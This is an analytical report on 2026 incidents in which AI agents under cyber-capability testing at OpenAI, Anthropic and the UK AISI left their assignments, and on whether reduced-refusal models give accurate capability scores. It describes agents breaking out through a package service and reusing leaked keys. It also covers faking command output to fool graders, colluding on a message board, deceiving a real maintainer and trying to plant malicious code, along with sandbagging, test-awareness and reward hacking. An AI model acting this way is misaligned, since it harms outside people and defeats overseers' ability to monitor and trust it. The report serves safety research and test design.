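AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The maintainer refused the code, and a suspicious member of the public opened it only in an isolated environment, to which the agent briefly gained access. AISI admits that several attempts came close to succeeding, and that human vigilance stopped them rather than any technical barrier.

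On the morning of July 28, AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of its systems through an anonymity network, and it stopped every run within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had nothing designed to monitor the test as it ran. By then, the unsanctioned activity had been going on for up to three days.

Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs were affected, compared with one of Sol's 35, but the runs weren't independent, because later agents found and reused what earlier ones had left behind. AISI says a single agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained line of activity. It can't yet say when the agents recognised that they were dealing with real people, or how far they thought their surroundings were part of a fictional exercise.

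ComplexDiscovery warns against conflating a sandbox escape with acting outside the scope of a test. AISI's agents exceeded their scope but did not escape their sandbox, while OpenAI's agents did both.

### The argument for justifying each reduction

AISI says testing with internet access and with the developers' classifiers off has been common practice. Testers who follow common practice don't have to explain why a particular model needs fewer safeguards for a particular task. The incidents strengthened the view that testers should have to explain this each time, because the test itself can now do harm.

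Part of the argument for limits is that these tests can put outsiders at risk. Hugging Face, the open-source maintainer and the security company whose scanner ran Claude's package never agreed to take part in a test. Anthropic now says that developers have to change how they assess cyber tests, which used to look safe because everything inside them was fictional. It says a capable agent is a substantial threat even in an environment that contains nothing sensitive.

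The argument also depends on how quickly models change. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and it says it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as the models improved. The benefit was also modest in this case, because the agents needed the internet mainly to download tools. AISI could presumably have allowed that without letting them write to strangers. If someone had been required to justify open access for Mythos 5 in particular, they might well have asked why the agents needed unrestricted access.

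The answer to the same question would often be different for the classifiers. OpenAI says its production classifiers would have flagged the models' work on ExploitGym as unsafe, so leaving them on would have spoiled the measurement. A rule requiring a reason for every reduction would therefore still allow many reductions. It would matter most for safeguards that testers remove out of habit or that the test environment happens to lack.

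The organisations involved clearly give more support to justifying internet access case by case than to justifying each reduction in refusals. At AISI, internet access must now be "actively justified rather than a default". AISI hasn't said the same about classifiers, or said that it will stop switching them off. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* also calls for an urgent discussion about standards for internet access. OpenAI comes closest to applying the idea to refusals. In August, it promised to review how it assesses outside testers' requests for internet access "or lowered safeguards", but it promised only a review, and only for tests run by others. Anthropic defends running these tests without the public product's safeguards, provided the containment is good enough.

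METR and Redwood Research don't argue for either in their joint report. Their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists the effectiveness of safeguards among the questions left out. The Decoder reported that METR itself demands independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, with access to training data. Cotra called the attack a "major warning shot" in an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, but this was her personal view.

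Their findings may still indirectly support the case for limits. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If that is true, a tester can't assume that a strong sandbox makes it safe to remove all other safeguards. But this doesn't show that refusals are the right safeguard to keep, since closer monitoring or better training in how to behave within a task might do more good.

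None of these organisations proposes to end reduced-refusal testing, though several stopped their tests temporarily. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations, Irregular paused the affected ones, and OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. These were emergency measures, and all three companies still defend this kind of testing. Willison, who was more critical, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets when they had internet access and no cyber classifiers. He was surprised by the lack of any network sandboxing, which is a complaint about how AISI set up the test.

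Bernie Sanders, the independent US senator, made the most sweeping demand. After the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, he asked the companies to suspend development altogether, according to Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian's coverage. A suspension would presumably also end most tests of new models, but his reason was that the companies could no longer control their models, and he did not specifically object to reduced refusals.

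A defender of the existing practice can point out that the tests gave AISI the clearest case it had seen of an agent trying to deceive and manipulate real people without being prompted to. AISI says it exists to uncover this kind of behaviour before such models become more widely available. Under stricter limits, the behaviour might have first appeared when customers were using the model.

That is a good reason to keep testing capable agents with few restrictions, but a weaker reason to expose strangers to them. OpenAI's decoy tests after July show that a developer can measure at least some of this behaviour without a real victim. Decoys may miss some of it, because an agent might treat an obviously artificial maintainer differently from a real one, and AISI's finding was striking partly because the person was real. But AISI didn't set out to study deception of the public, so it would be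 odd to justify the open connection by what it happened to reveal.

To justify a reduction case by case, a tester also needs to estimate how likely it is to go wrong, and the published figures vary widely. Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122, or about one in 12. The rates differ partly because AISI included failed attempts and minor actions, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from AISI's open internet connection. Even the lower rate isn't very reassuring when developers run tests on this scale, since a batch of 20,000 runs would produce nearly one break-in on average.

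The number of incidents is also uncertain because the public mostly knows only what the companies chose to disclose. Google saw no need to announce the Gemini break-ins, reasoning that they had caused no damage, and confirmed them only after the Wall Street Journal reported them in September. Security experts criticized Irregular's published review for omitting the total number of incidents in its tests, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge a related pressure on their own work. They knew while writing that their report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators after the next serious incident, and they say this affected some of their judgment calls, though they stand by their conclusions.

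## Whether a reduced-refusal model gives a true measure of capability

The risk to outsiders would be easier to defend if these tests reliably measured what a model can do. The case for them depends on the assumption that removing refusals leaves the model otherwise unchanged. If it also changes the model's skill or effort, a tester may take the risk and still get an inaccurate measure of capability.

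The right measure of capability depends on whether a developer wants to know what the weights can do under the best conditions anybody could arrange, what a determined misuser could get out of the released product, or what the product does in ordinary use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a case where these differed, a test of whether the model could run an online influence campaign by itself. The fully trained version refused, which is roughly what an ordinary user would see. The helpful-only version fell well short of the ability needed, which is evidence about the weights. A misuser who got past the refusals therefore probably couldn't get the model to run such a campaign either. If the helpful-only version had succeeded, Anthropic would have needed another test to learn how much of that ability a misuser could reach.

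| What the tester wants to know | What to test | How the score can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| What the weights can do | A helpful-only model with good tools and many attempts | Removing refusals may have changed the model's skill or effort |
| What a determined misuser could get | The released product, attacked by skilled testers with plenty of time | Somebody may later find a jailbreak the testers missed |
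| What happens in ordinary use | The released product, given typical requests | A refusal may hide either great ability or none |

A model with its classifiers off and its refusal training intact can also show what it is capable of, as long as it rarely refuses the tasks. Anthropic appears to choose between this kind of model and a helpful-only one by subject. When it checked Opus 5's test transcripts for signs that the model was holding back, the transcripts on chemical and biological weapons came from a helpful-only snapshot (a copy saved during training), and the cyber transcripts came from the final model.

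### How helpful-only models differ from ordinary ones

*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026), a study from the MATS and Anthropic Fellows research programmes, examined five existing models. Three were helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The other two were Jinx 32B (a helpful-only version of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B) and a Qwen3.5 model altered to remove its refusals.

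Some reduced-refusal models still refused requests. Helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often declined requests from StrongREJECT, a set of harmful prompts, and helpful-only Opus 4.5 sometimes did. Sonnet 4.5 and Jinx also tended to disavow their harmful answers when the user asked about them afterwards.

The researchers also asked the models eight open-ended questions, a standard check for misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that the developer didn't intend. Jinx often gave misaligned answers, such as suggesting crimes to users or writing that it wanted to dominate the world. Sonnet 4 did so much more rarely, and its misaligned answers mostly expressed a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help people better.

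Most of the models supported users who voiced delusions. This could affect capability scores, although the study didn't test that. For example, a test might measure how much a model helps an amateur with a difficult laboratory task. Much of that help may consist of telling the amateur that a step is wrong, so a model that agrees with everything might be less useful than the ordinary version with its refusals bypassed.

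The researchers also could not restore refusals with a system prompt. The models kept helping with harmful requests when the prompt explicitly told them to refuse, even though they could follow other system prompts. A helpful-only model with a cautious prompt is therefore a poor substitute for the released product.

The clearest numbers concern political censorship. Alibaba's Qwen models refuse many questions that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, or answer them from the party's point of view. One of the researchers gave these figures for the models when they reasoned before answering:

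| Model | Refused or gave a party-line answer | Gave a party-line answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Qwen3.5 | 93.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5 with refusals removed | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| Jinx 32B | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| Helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

The altered Qwen3.5 model never refused these questions but gave slanted answers instead, so a tester who counted only refusals would have wrongly thought the censorship was gone. The same thing could presumably happen in a weapons test if a developer had trained its model to give vague or wrong answers as well as to refuse.

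The study measured the models' character and compliance rather than their skill at dangerous tasks, so its results don't show that the published scores for hacking or biology are wrong. The researchers had no public information about how developers trained the existing models, so they couldn't say why some turned out so much worse than others.

### Why removing refusals changes other behaviour

To look for a cause, the researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models to comply with harmful requests. Many of the same problems appeared, and the misalignment generally grew as training went on. When they replaced the harmful examples with the same amount of benign data, the models rarely complied with harmful requests and showed no egregious misalignment, so further training alone did not cause the problems.

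The likely explanation is "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* traces this to patterns inside the model that correspond to characters. Training a model on bad advice made several patterns linked to misaligned characters more active, and these patterns helped cause the bad behaviour. A model trained to answer every harmful request may similarly learn to act like a character who would answer them.

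OpenAI saw something similar in its own helpful-only version of GPT-4o. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that this model had a misalignment score of 7% before any further training, and attributes the score to the helpful-only training. Further training on certain datasets, including harmless ones, raised the score to up to three times that level. The researchers didn't know whether this was specific to that model.

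Other models may be less susceptible. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o but found it far from universal in 12 open-source models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. They studied narrow tasks such as insecure code rather than the removal of refusals, so their result doesn't show that helpful-only models are unaffected, but it does suggest that testers should check each one.

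Developers can also avoid much of the damage. The helpful-only study trained models on a "constitution" describing a coherent character that helps with everything. Those models were less misaligned and disavowed their answers less often. They also more reliably refused when instructed to, and still complied with harmful requests otherwise. However, they continued to validate delusions, and the versions with the most thorough character training were more likely to underperform on purpose.

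### Whether the skill survives

Ko, Yang and colleagues (2025) test ability more directly in *Building Helpful-Only Large Language Models*. They started from Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model not yet trained as an assistant, and built a helpful-only version from public data. They compared it with an ordinary version built from the same data without their changes, and with a copy of the ordinary version whose refusals they had removed through later training.

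| Measure | Ordinary version | Built as helpful-only | Refusals stripped later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate on harmful or harmful-looking prompts | 53.0% | 15.1% | 21.6% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 63.6 | 63.5 | 63.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 63.2 | 66.3 | 23.4 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 49.4 | 47.7 | 34.0 |
| HELP (judging which answer is more helpful) | 30.1% | 69.9% | 52.6% |

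The model built as helpful-only kept its general ability. The model stripped of its safeguards lost almost two-thirds of its mathematics score, but its multiple-choice score barely changed. Dombrowski and colleagues found that stripping safeguards hardly affected accuracy, but they also relied on multiple-choice questions, so they could have missed similar damage.

The result also matters if the weights are stolen. A thief who removes the refusals clumsily might end up with a weaker model than the one the developer tested, though a more careful thief might not.

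Ko and colleagues created the HELP benchmark because they wanted models that could judge answers under different safety policies. In each of its 196 pairs of answers, the harmful answer is the more helpful one, and the model has to pick it. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o scored 19%, apparently because it applied its own safety rules. A high score shows that a model can set such rules aside when it judges an answer, but not that it could carry out a dangerous task. The comparison also covers only one small model, and the researchers didn't report margins of error.

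### Underperforming on purpose

A model may deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call "sandbagging". The helpful-only study tested for this with simple arithmetic problems. The researchers gave each model information suggesting that a high score would interfere with a goal set in its system prompt, then checked whether it did worse.

Helpful-only Opus 4.5 sandbagged much more often than the ordinary version when it had such a goal. This may be because, in their written reasoning, the ordinary version often recognised the situation as a test and dismissed it, while the helpful-only version explicitly put the goal ahead of accuracy. The other existing helpful-only models sandbagged about as much as their ordinary counterparts or less. Some of the models with the most thorough character training occasionally sandbagged without any assigned goal, after inventing one such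 as getting deployed.

Most capability tests ask only for a good result, so this finding may not apply to them. It is more relevant to long agentic tests, where a model gets a goal and reads many files, any of which might give it a reason to do badly. Underestimating capability is also more dangerous than overestimating it, because it makes a capable model look safe.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a check for sandbagging and refusals in its dangerous-capability tests. Another Claude model graded a random sample of 1,000 transcripts, and a researcher reviewed the suspicious ones. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging. It repeated the check with 850 Opus 5 transcripts, and the grader flagged 18. In 16 of those, the model found a way to get more points but didn't use it because that would have been gaming the test. Passing up those points lowers the score but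 probably makes it more accurate.

These checks would catch a model that wrote down its intention to fail, or failed in an obviously strange way. Anthropic admits in the Opus 4.6 card that subtle sandbagging that the model never mentions "could easily go undetected". The company thinks current models are unlikely to sandbag consistently without sometimes revealing it, but is less sure about future ones.

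### Noticing the test

Models are also getting better at telling when they are being tested. In UK AI Security Institute findings reproduced by Anthropic, Opus 5 was right 95% of the time when asked to tell real deployment data from synthetic copies, compared with 72% for Opus 4.7. But it mentioned that it might be in a test in only 9.8% of the institute's ordinary runs, so testers can't conclude that it hasn't detected a test just because it doesn't mention one. Anthropic found a small example of this in an expense audit, where the model's internal activity seemed to include the thought "maybe the grader is lenient", although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned a grader.

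A model's refusal rate also seems to depend on what kind of test it thinks it is taking. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) gave Qwen3-32B, with its refusals intact, 55 harmful prompts and collected 500 responses to each. They chose prompts that had often led the model to remark on being tested. It refused 34.7% of the time when it wrote nothing about a test, 42.6% when it thought the user was testing its abilities, and 79.8% when it thought the user was testing its safety.

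Those differences could have come from the prompts, since a more obviously dangerous request might prompt both a refusal and a suspicion of being tested. To find out, Zhuang and Aranguri took responses in which the model hadn't mentioned a test, inserted one sentence into its reasoning, and let it continue. When the sentence suggested that the user was testing its ability to follow complex instructions, the model refused 48.8% of the time. When it suggested a test of the model's ability to refuse, the rate was 70.7%. A plain suggestion that the user was testing it gave 58.7%. (One passage in the paper reverses the direction of these effects, but the detailed results are clear.)

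Four of the five sentences about abilities led to fewer refusals than the plain suggestion did, but the refusal rate with every inserted sentence was higher than the 42.3% for the original responses. Testers using an ordinary model will therefore probably lose fewer results to refusals if they present a task as a test of skill than if it looks like a safety test, but they may still lose more than if the model didn't suspect a test.

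This is an argument for helpful-only models, which are much less likely to refuse when they suspect a test. But the experiment measured whether the model complied, not how well it did the work, so it doesn't show whether a model that notices a test also tries less hard. Anthropic looked for this by examining Opus 4.6's internal activity on LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, and found no evidence of sandbagging. But it called the investigation preliminary, and LAB-Bench isn't one of the dangerous-capability tests that Anthropic's policy requires.

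### Testing several versions and taking the highest score

A developer can test several versions of a model instead of relying on one. Anthropic tested several ordinary snapshots of Opus 4.6, several helpful-only ones, and the version it planned to release. Some did better on weapons-related tests and others on cyber or autonomy tests. Anthropic's final assessment included the scores from every snapshot, and many of its published dangerous-capability results come from whichever snapshot scored highest.

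This answers much of the objection to helpful-only models. If helpful-only training has damaged a model's skill, an ordinary snapshot may reveal the loss by scoring higher. If an ordinary snapshot refuses, a helpful-only one may complete the task. Anthropic found examples of the second case when it searched about 200 tasks for any on which a later snapshot did clearly worse than an earlier one. There were eight:

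- On three tasks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, later ordinary snapshots refused often. The helpful-only snapshot didn't refuse and scored highly.
- On two more weapons-related tasks, the scores fell without many refusals. Anthropic didn't fully understand why, but thought the cause was harmless variation.
- On one cyber task, the model had a quirk that hurt its results when it had less room for text. With more room, the problem disappeared.
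- Two AI research tasks were close to their maximum scores and open to cheating, and even the worst snapshot did quite well.

The three weapons tasks are good evidence that helpful-only testing can reveal ability that refusals hide. The cyber task shows that the test's set-up can also lower a score, even when the model doesn't refuse and is capable of the task.

Taking the highest score can overestimate capability. Suppose five snapshots can each solve half of the tasks in a set of 100. Luck would move their scores by about five points in either direction, and the best of the five would average about 56%. That error is acceptable for a safety decision. But the highest score will still be too low if every version has the same weakness, such as underperforming on purpose or doing badly because the tester gave it poor tools.

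### What would settle the question

A developer could also use the layer-by-layer tests that show what each safeguard does to check whether a helpful-only version is a fair stand-in for the original. It would have to make that version from the released model's weights, give every version the same tasks, tools, time limits and number of attempts, and grade them all the same way. It would also have to publish how often each version refused and how often it succeeded, with margins of error for both.

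The comparison should also include harmless tasks of similar difficulty, such as fixing a complicated software bug alongside exploiting one. If the ordinary and helpful-only versions fix bugs equally well but the helpful-only version writes many more working exploits, refusals probably explain the difference. If the helpful-only version is also worse at fixing bugs, its training has probably damaged it and made its exploit score too low.

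Ko and colleagues did something close to this for general ability, but not for dangerous tasks. Anthropic compared model versions on dangerous tasks, but for the three tasks where refusals mattered, it reported only that the helpful-only snapshot scored highly.

Such a comparison would need many tasks. If two versions each solve about half of 100 tasks, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 14 percentage points, so a real gap of 10 points could easily be missed. With 898 tasks, the size of ExploitGym, the margin falls to about 5 points. Comparing the versions task by task would usually narrow it further, because the same tasks tend to be hard for both.

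## Whether missing refusals caused the incidents, and how such tests should be run

Comparing helpful-only and ordinary versions would mean running more tests with refusals removed, so it matters why models under test attacked real systems between April and July 2026. The most obvious possible cause is the missing safeguards. The barriers around the models may also have been too weak, or the models may have learned in training to pursue a goal past the limits of an assignment. These explanations can all be partly true, but each requires a different fix.

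Why the agents left their assignments is a separate question from why they were able to reach real systems. The table compares the conditions in the three cases.

| Condition | OpenAI | Anthropic, with Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking classifiers | Off | Off | Off |
| Refusal training | Intact in GPT-5.6 Sol, unclear in the research model | Intact | AISI does not report removing it |
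| Route to the internet | Agents broke through a package service | Left open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| What the agents were told | Use only the intended flaw | No internet access, but no limit on where to look | Which networks were in scope, but not how to use the internet |
| Obstacle in the task | Many tasks may have been impossible | Some targets were hard to reach | Some prompts wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed |

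The classifiers were off in every case. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did, and OpenAI makes a similar claim about its classifiers. But a classifier that stops a model from writing exploits also stops the test. Not running the test would have prevented the incidents too, so these claims don't show that a missing refusal made the agents leave their assignments.

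### OpenAI's experiment with its production setup

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment OpenAI ran afterwards, for which it built a new evaluation of how readily a model compromises systems outside the scope of its ExploitGym task. OpenAI compared the light, generic system prompts it uses for research models with the system prompt and harness of Codex. With the Codex setup, this tendency could fall to less than 1% of the baseline.

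That figure is relative, so if agents had attacked out-of-scope systems in 20% of runs before, they would do so in fewer than 0.2% with the Codex setup. OpenAI doesn't give the actual baseline, the number of runs or the margin of error, and it calls the experiments preliminary. It also says that the tendency "can" drop this far, which may describe the best result rather than the average. The report is also inconsistent, crediting the Codex harness in one passage and the ChatGPT harness in another.

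Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have checked the result. The inquiry by Wijk and colleagues didn't cover safeguards, and they didn't see OpenAI's report before it was published.

Even so, an effect of this size would matter. About 1,200 agents used the message board in July, and a hundredth of that is 12. This is only a rough illustration, because using the board isn't the same as compromising a system. The real reduction could be larger, because many agents joined only after finding messages from others, or smaller, because one agent set up the main board and more than 50 others found it within hours.

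OpenAI attributes the drop to the system prompt and the harness, not to misuse refusals. The cautions in the Codex prompt concern how the model goes about its work and don't forbid hacking. OpenAI changed the prompt and the harness together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. It suggests that a tester could leave some behavioural safeguards on while asking the model to write exploits.

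OpenAI hasn't published how many ExploitGym tasks the models solved legitimately with the Codex setup, so it is unclear whether using that setup would make the test less accurate. If the models solved as many tasks with it as without it, there would be little reason to test without it. If they solved fewer, testers would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for safety. They would also need to read the solutions to tasks the models solved only without the setup, because some of those might have been cheats that shouldn't have counted.

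### Reviewing actions and reading the models' reasoning

OpenAI also ran auto-review on a set of transcripts from the attack and found that the reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. Those flags would probably have been enough to alert a person, since the attack took days and involved a great many steps.

The weakness of this finding is that OpenAI already knew the transcripts contained an attack. OpenAI doesn't report how often auto-review flags permitted actions in a hacking test, where an agent is supposed to run commands that would look alarming anywhere else. If it flagged half of those commands, testers would soon ignore it or switch it off.

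An agent may also tamper with the record of its actions. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had developed a way to appear to run one command while running another. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7%, contained output faked this way. All the examples the investigators found were small experiments, and the transcripts showed the agents preparing the trick. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and the investigators saw no reasoning about fooling people.

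OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. This is hard to reconcile with the faked output in the transcripts it gave the investigators, although the two accounts may concern different runs or different records. Either way, a tester needs a record that the agent cannot alter, showing what the machine actually did.

The case for monitoring the models' written reasoning looks stronger. OpenAI had long monitored reasoning in some of its internal work, but mainly when staff used models for coding rather than in research tests. It says its current system would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents openly discussed their cheating in their reasoning, and one also wrote about whether its thoughts were being logged.

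The page would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. On June 27, OpenAI's responders already knew about the message board and let the run continue. Monitoring a model's reasoning may also become less reliable. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says its results highlight the need for ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works.

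### Why safety training didn't stop Claude

If missing refusals were the main cause, models that still had refusal training should have behaved better. The Anthropic cases help test this because all three Claude models had been through normal safety training.

Refusal training mostly teaches a model to recognise requests it shouldn't fulfil. The request here was for a legitimate capture-the-flag exercise in what Anthropic described as a simulation without internet access. A model that believed this had no reason to refuse, and refusing would have meant failing an ordinary security exercise. The danger appeared later, when Claude reached strangers' machines. It then needed to notice that its instructions misdescribed its environment and stop, which is a different skill from turning down a harmful request.

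The three models differed in how well they did this:

- In two of its four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It continued in all four.
- Claude Mythos 5 never reconsidered its conclusion that it was in a simulation, even after it had tried to obtain money to pay for a phone number so that it could register an account. When real scanners installed the package, it took them for characters in the exercise.
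- The internal research model stopped when it noticed that the machine it had broken into sat in a cloud account with no connection to the challenge.

Anthropic says the pattern is consistent with newer models responding better, but warns that this was not a controlled comparison. The caution is justified because two of the models were involved in only one run each and the three scenarios differed.

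Anthropic considers the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". This description fits the Mythos 5 run fairly well, because a false statement in the prompt gave the model a reason to doubt what it saw, but it fits the Opus 4.7 runs less well. Anthropic says that models that recognised a system as real carried on because they assumed it was part of the challenge. It also reports that Opus 4.7 reasoned this way in only two of the four runs, which leaves the other two unexplained.

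Mythos 5 behaved similarly in AISI's test, where nobody had told it that it had no internet access. An agent there wrote that "we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real", referring to the platform that hosts the open-source project it attacked, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. But it seems to have treated the developers as part of the test. In Anthropic's run, Mythos 5 had taken the year 2026 as proof that its surroundings were staged. The model drew opposite conclusions from the same date but tried to get malicious code into public software both times, so correcting the false prompt might not have been enough. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which AISI published in October, examines why Mythos 5 attempted the attack.

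All this is evidence against relying on refusal training to contain an agent. It doesn't show that such training has no effect, because Anthropic didn't run the same tests with helpful-only versions, which might have gone further or stopped less often.

### What weak containment explains

Better containment would have kept the agents away from outsiders in all three cases, because none of them could have reached a real company from a machine with no route to the internet. This is true regardless of what the models believed or how they were trained, which is why every organisation involved has made containment a priority.

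The Irregular and AISI tests failed in quite different ways. In the Irregular tests, Claude went through a connection that was already open and then used basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords. Checking the connections before the test would probably have prevented this. AISI's agents didn't try to break out of their virtual machines, and didn't need to, because AISI had given them internet access.

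OpenAI's agents got through its barriers by finding previously unknown flaws. On July 9, for example, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent from reaching the internet, but it got out through the package service instead. That service was meant to make the test safer by keeping agents from contacting public registries directly, but it became the weakest point because so many agents could reach it. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access.

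Containment doesn't explain why the agents tried to get out. The cause matters because a developer can't rule out undiscovered flaws in its barriers, and a model that searches for such flaws in thousands of runs is much more likely to find one than a model that stays on its task.

### Impossible tasks and the habits of training

The tasks themselves gave the agents a reason to look for another way to complete them. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

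ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw, according to Wijk and colleagues. If that share holds across the whole set, roughly 270 to 360 tasks are impossible to solve as intended, which is more than the 198 that no model had solved. Either the estimate is too high, or models have got correct answers to some of the impossible tasks by other means. The second possibility would be a problem for anyone using the score to measure skill.

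Hard tasks also take longer, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer it let them reason. So the long reasoning times meant to produce an accurate score also gave agents more time to stray from the task.

OpenAI traces part of the behaviour back to training. One agent had to reproduce a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it, and was rewarded. Another had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a website that offered no way to set one. It discovered that it had administrator rights on the machine, used them to change the time, and was also rewarded. Training strengthens whatever earns a reward, so a model rewarded for such shortcuts will probably try more of them.

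OpenAI reviewed the models' reasoning and found that cheating had increased over the training runs behind the incident. In one of those runs, agents also probed systems outside their tasks increasingly often. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about level, but more serious cases, such as sharing data they weren't meant to share, rose sharply. The research model had been in training while the earlier message board was in use, so by July it may have learned that other agents existed and that contacting them was useful.

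This is good evidence that the habits existed before the test, but weaker evidence that training caused the attack. OpenAI identified the rise after the fact and shows it for only part of one run. A more convincing experiment would remove the rewarded shortcuts, train the model again, and see whether it still attacked out-of-scope systems. According to The Decoder, the independent investigations METR proposes would examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. Neither question was within the scope of the six-day investigation at OpenAI.

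The investigators found evidence that the agents knew the rules. OpenAI had told them to use only the intended flaw and said they would fail if they used another method. Wijk and colleagues report that agents understood the attack on Hugging Face to be out of scope and unethical. They took part because they thought it would help the other agents, and they were generally inclined to help their peers. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool, which may be why they accepted assignments from strangers, although the investigators didn't study that.

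AISI's test allows a better comparison between models because all seven worked under the same conditions. Mythos 5 went out of bounds far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other five models never did. If missing classifiers and an open connection were enough to cause this behavior, the results should have been more even. The difference may partly reflect ability, since a weaker model might never get far enough to try going out of bounds. Agents also reused what earlier agents had left behind, which may have contributed to the difference.

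Poorly specified tasks also contributed at AISI. In a number of runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended scope. But AISI says this doesn't fully explain the incident, because some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. On July 21, a week before it discovered the incident, AISI had reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Leaving the intended route was therefore common, but the incident was unusual in how far some agents went.

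The missing misuse refusals are the least convincing of the three explanations. The training and the tasks better explain why agents left their assignments, and the weak containment explains how they reached outsiders. The missing instructions and action review may have mattered a lot, but that conclusion relies heavily on one preliminary experiment by OpenAI.

### Limiting what an agent can reach

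The developers' new rules mostly follow this reading. They still allow tests without blocking classifiers, and put the restrictions around the model instead.

AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except the cyber ranges. It is now adding them there and requiring a specific reason for any internet access. OpenAI has gone further for high-risk work, barring agents from accessing the internet either directly or through another service. When a task needs online material, the agents get it from a controlled store of saved pages.

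OpenAI also wants several barriers that don't depend on one another. If two barriers each fail in 1 run out of 100 and the failures are independent, both will fail in about 2 runs out of 20,000. If a single flaw opens both, they will fail together in 200. The package service was this kind of shared weakness in July. OpenAI has since put high-risk agents in virtual machines, with one set of network controls around each machine and another around the whole cluster. It plans to have its own models attack these barriers regularly to find flaws first.

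AISI rightly says that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". The model's behaviour still matters, because containment and that behaviour are only assumed to be independent barriers, and capable agents are good at finding where such assumptions are false.

### Telling agents the limits and giving them tasks they can solve

Stating a test's scope clearly takes little effort. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have used the internet at all if the prompt had explained which systems were in and out of scope. AISI's experience suggests that this is a little optimistic. Its prompt identified the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they weren't, and some agents still targeted people on the open internet. The prompt had no rules about using the internet or deceiving people. AISI says it hadn't been clear before that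 models with alignment training needed such instructions.

The OpenAI agents had a rule about which flaw to use, with a failing score for breaking it, and they put enormous effort into appearing to obey it. Presenting a limit only as a condition for earning points may encourage an agent to deceive the grader. It would be safer to state that other systems belong to real people and that the agent must leave them alone whatever happens to its score. None of the organisations has published a test comparing the two wordings.

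AISI is adding checks that its tasks are correctly described and that agents can solve them by the intended route. These checks make sense but are hard to do at the frontier, because the most informative tasks are the ones no model has solved yet, and a tester may not know whether such a task is very hard or impossible. Testers could include only tasks that a person has already solved, but that would exclude some of the most difficult problems and make the test less informative about models that exceed human experts. They could also give credit to an agent that correctly reports that it can't find a permitted solution, so that giving up is no longer the worst result.

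Testers could also shorten the runs, since agents strayed more the longer they worked. But AISI has found that raising the limit on an agent's computing effort changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. A short test might be safer but badly underestimate what a patient attacker could do. It seems better to reserve long runs for the environments with the strongest containment.

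### Watching a test and being able to stop it

After agents went unnoticed for up to three days, AISI is introducing real-time monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions during an evaluation. Anthropic is extending its continuous monitoring of test transcripts, and OpenAI aims to monitor every workload in which a model has tools.

OpenAI's most important change is to how it handles alerts. Its system should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying, and the most serious alerts page somebody at any hour. If the people on duty can't prove within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Under this rule, the responders on June 27 would have been expected to pause it, because they had already found that something was wrong.

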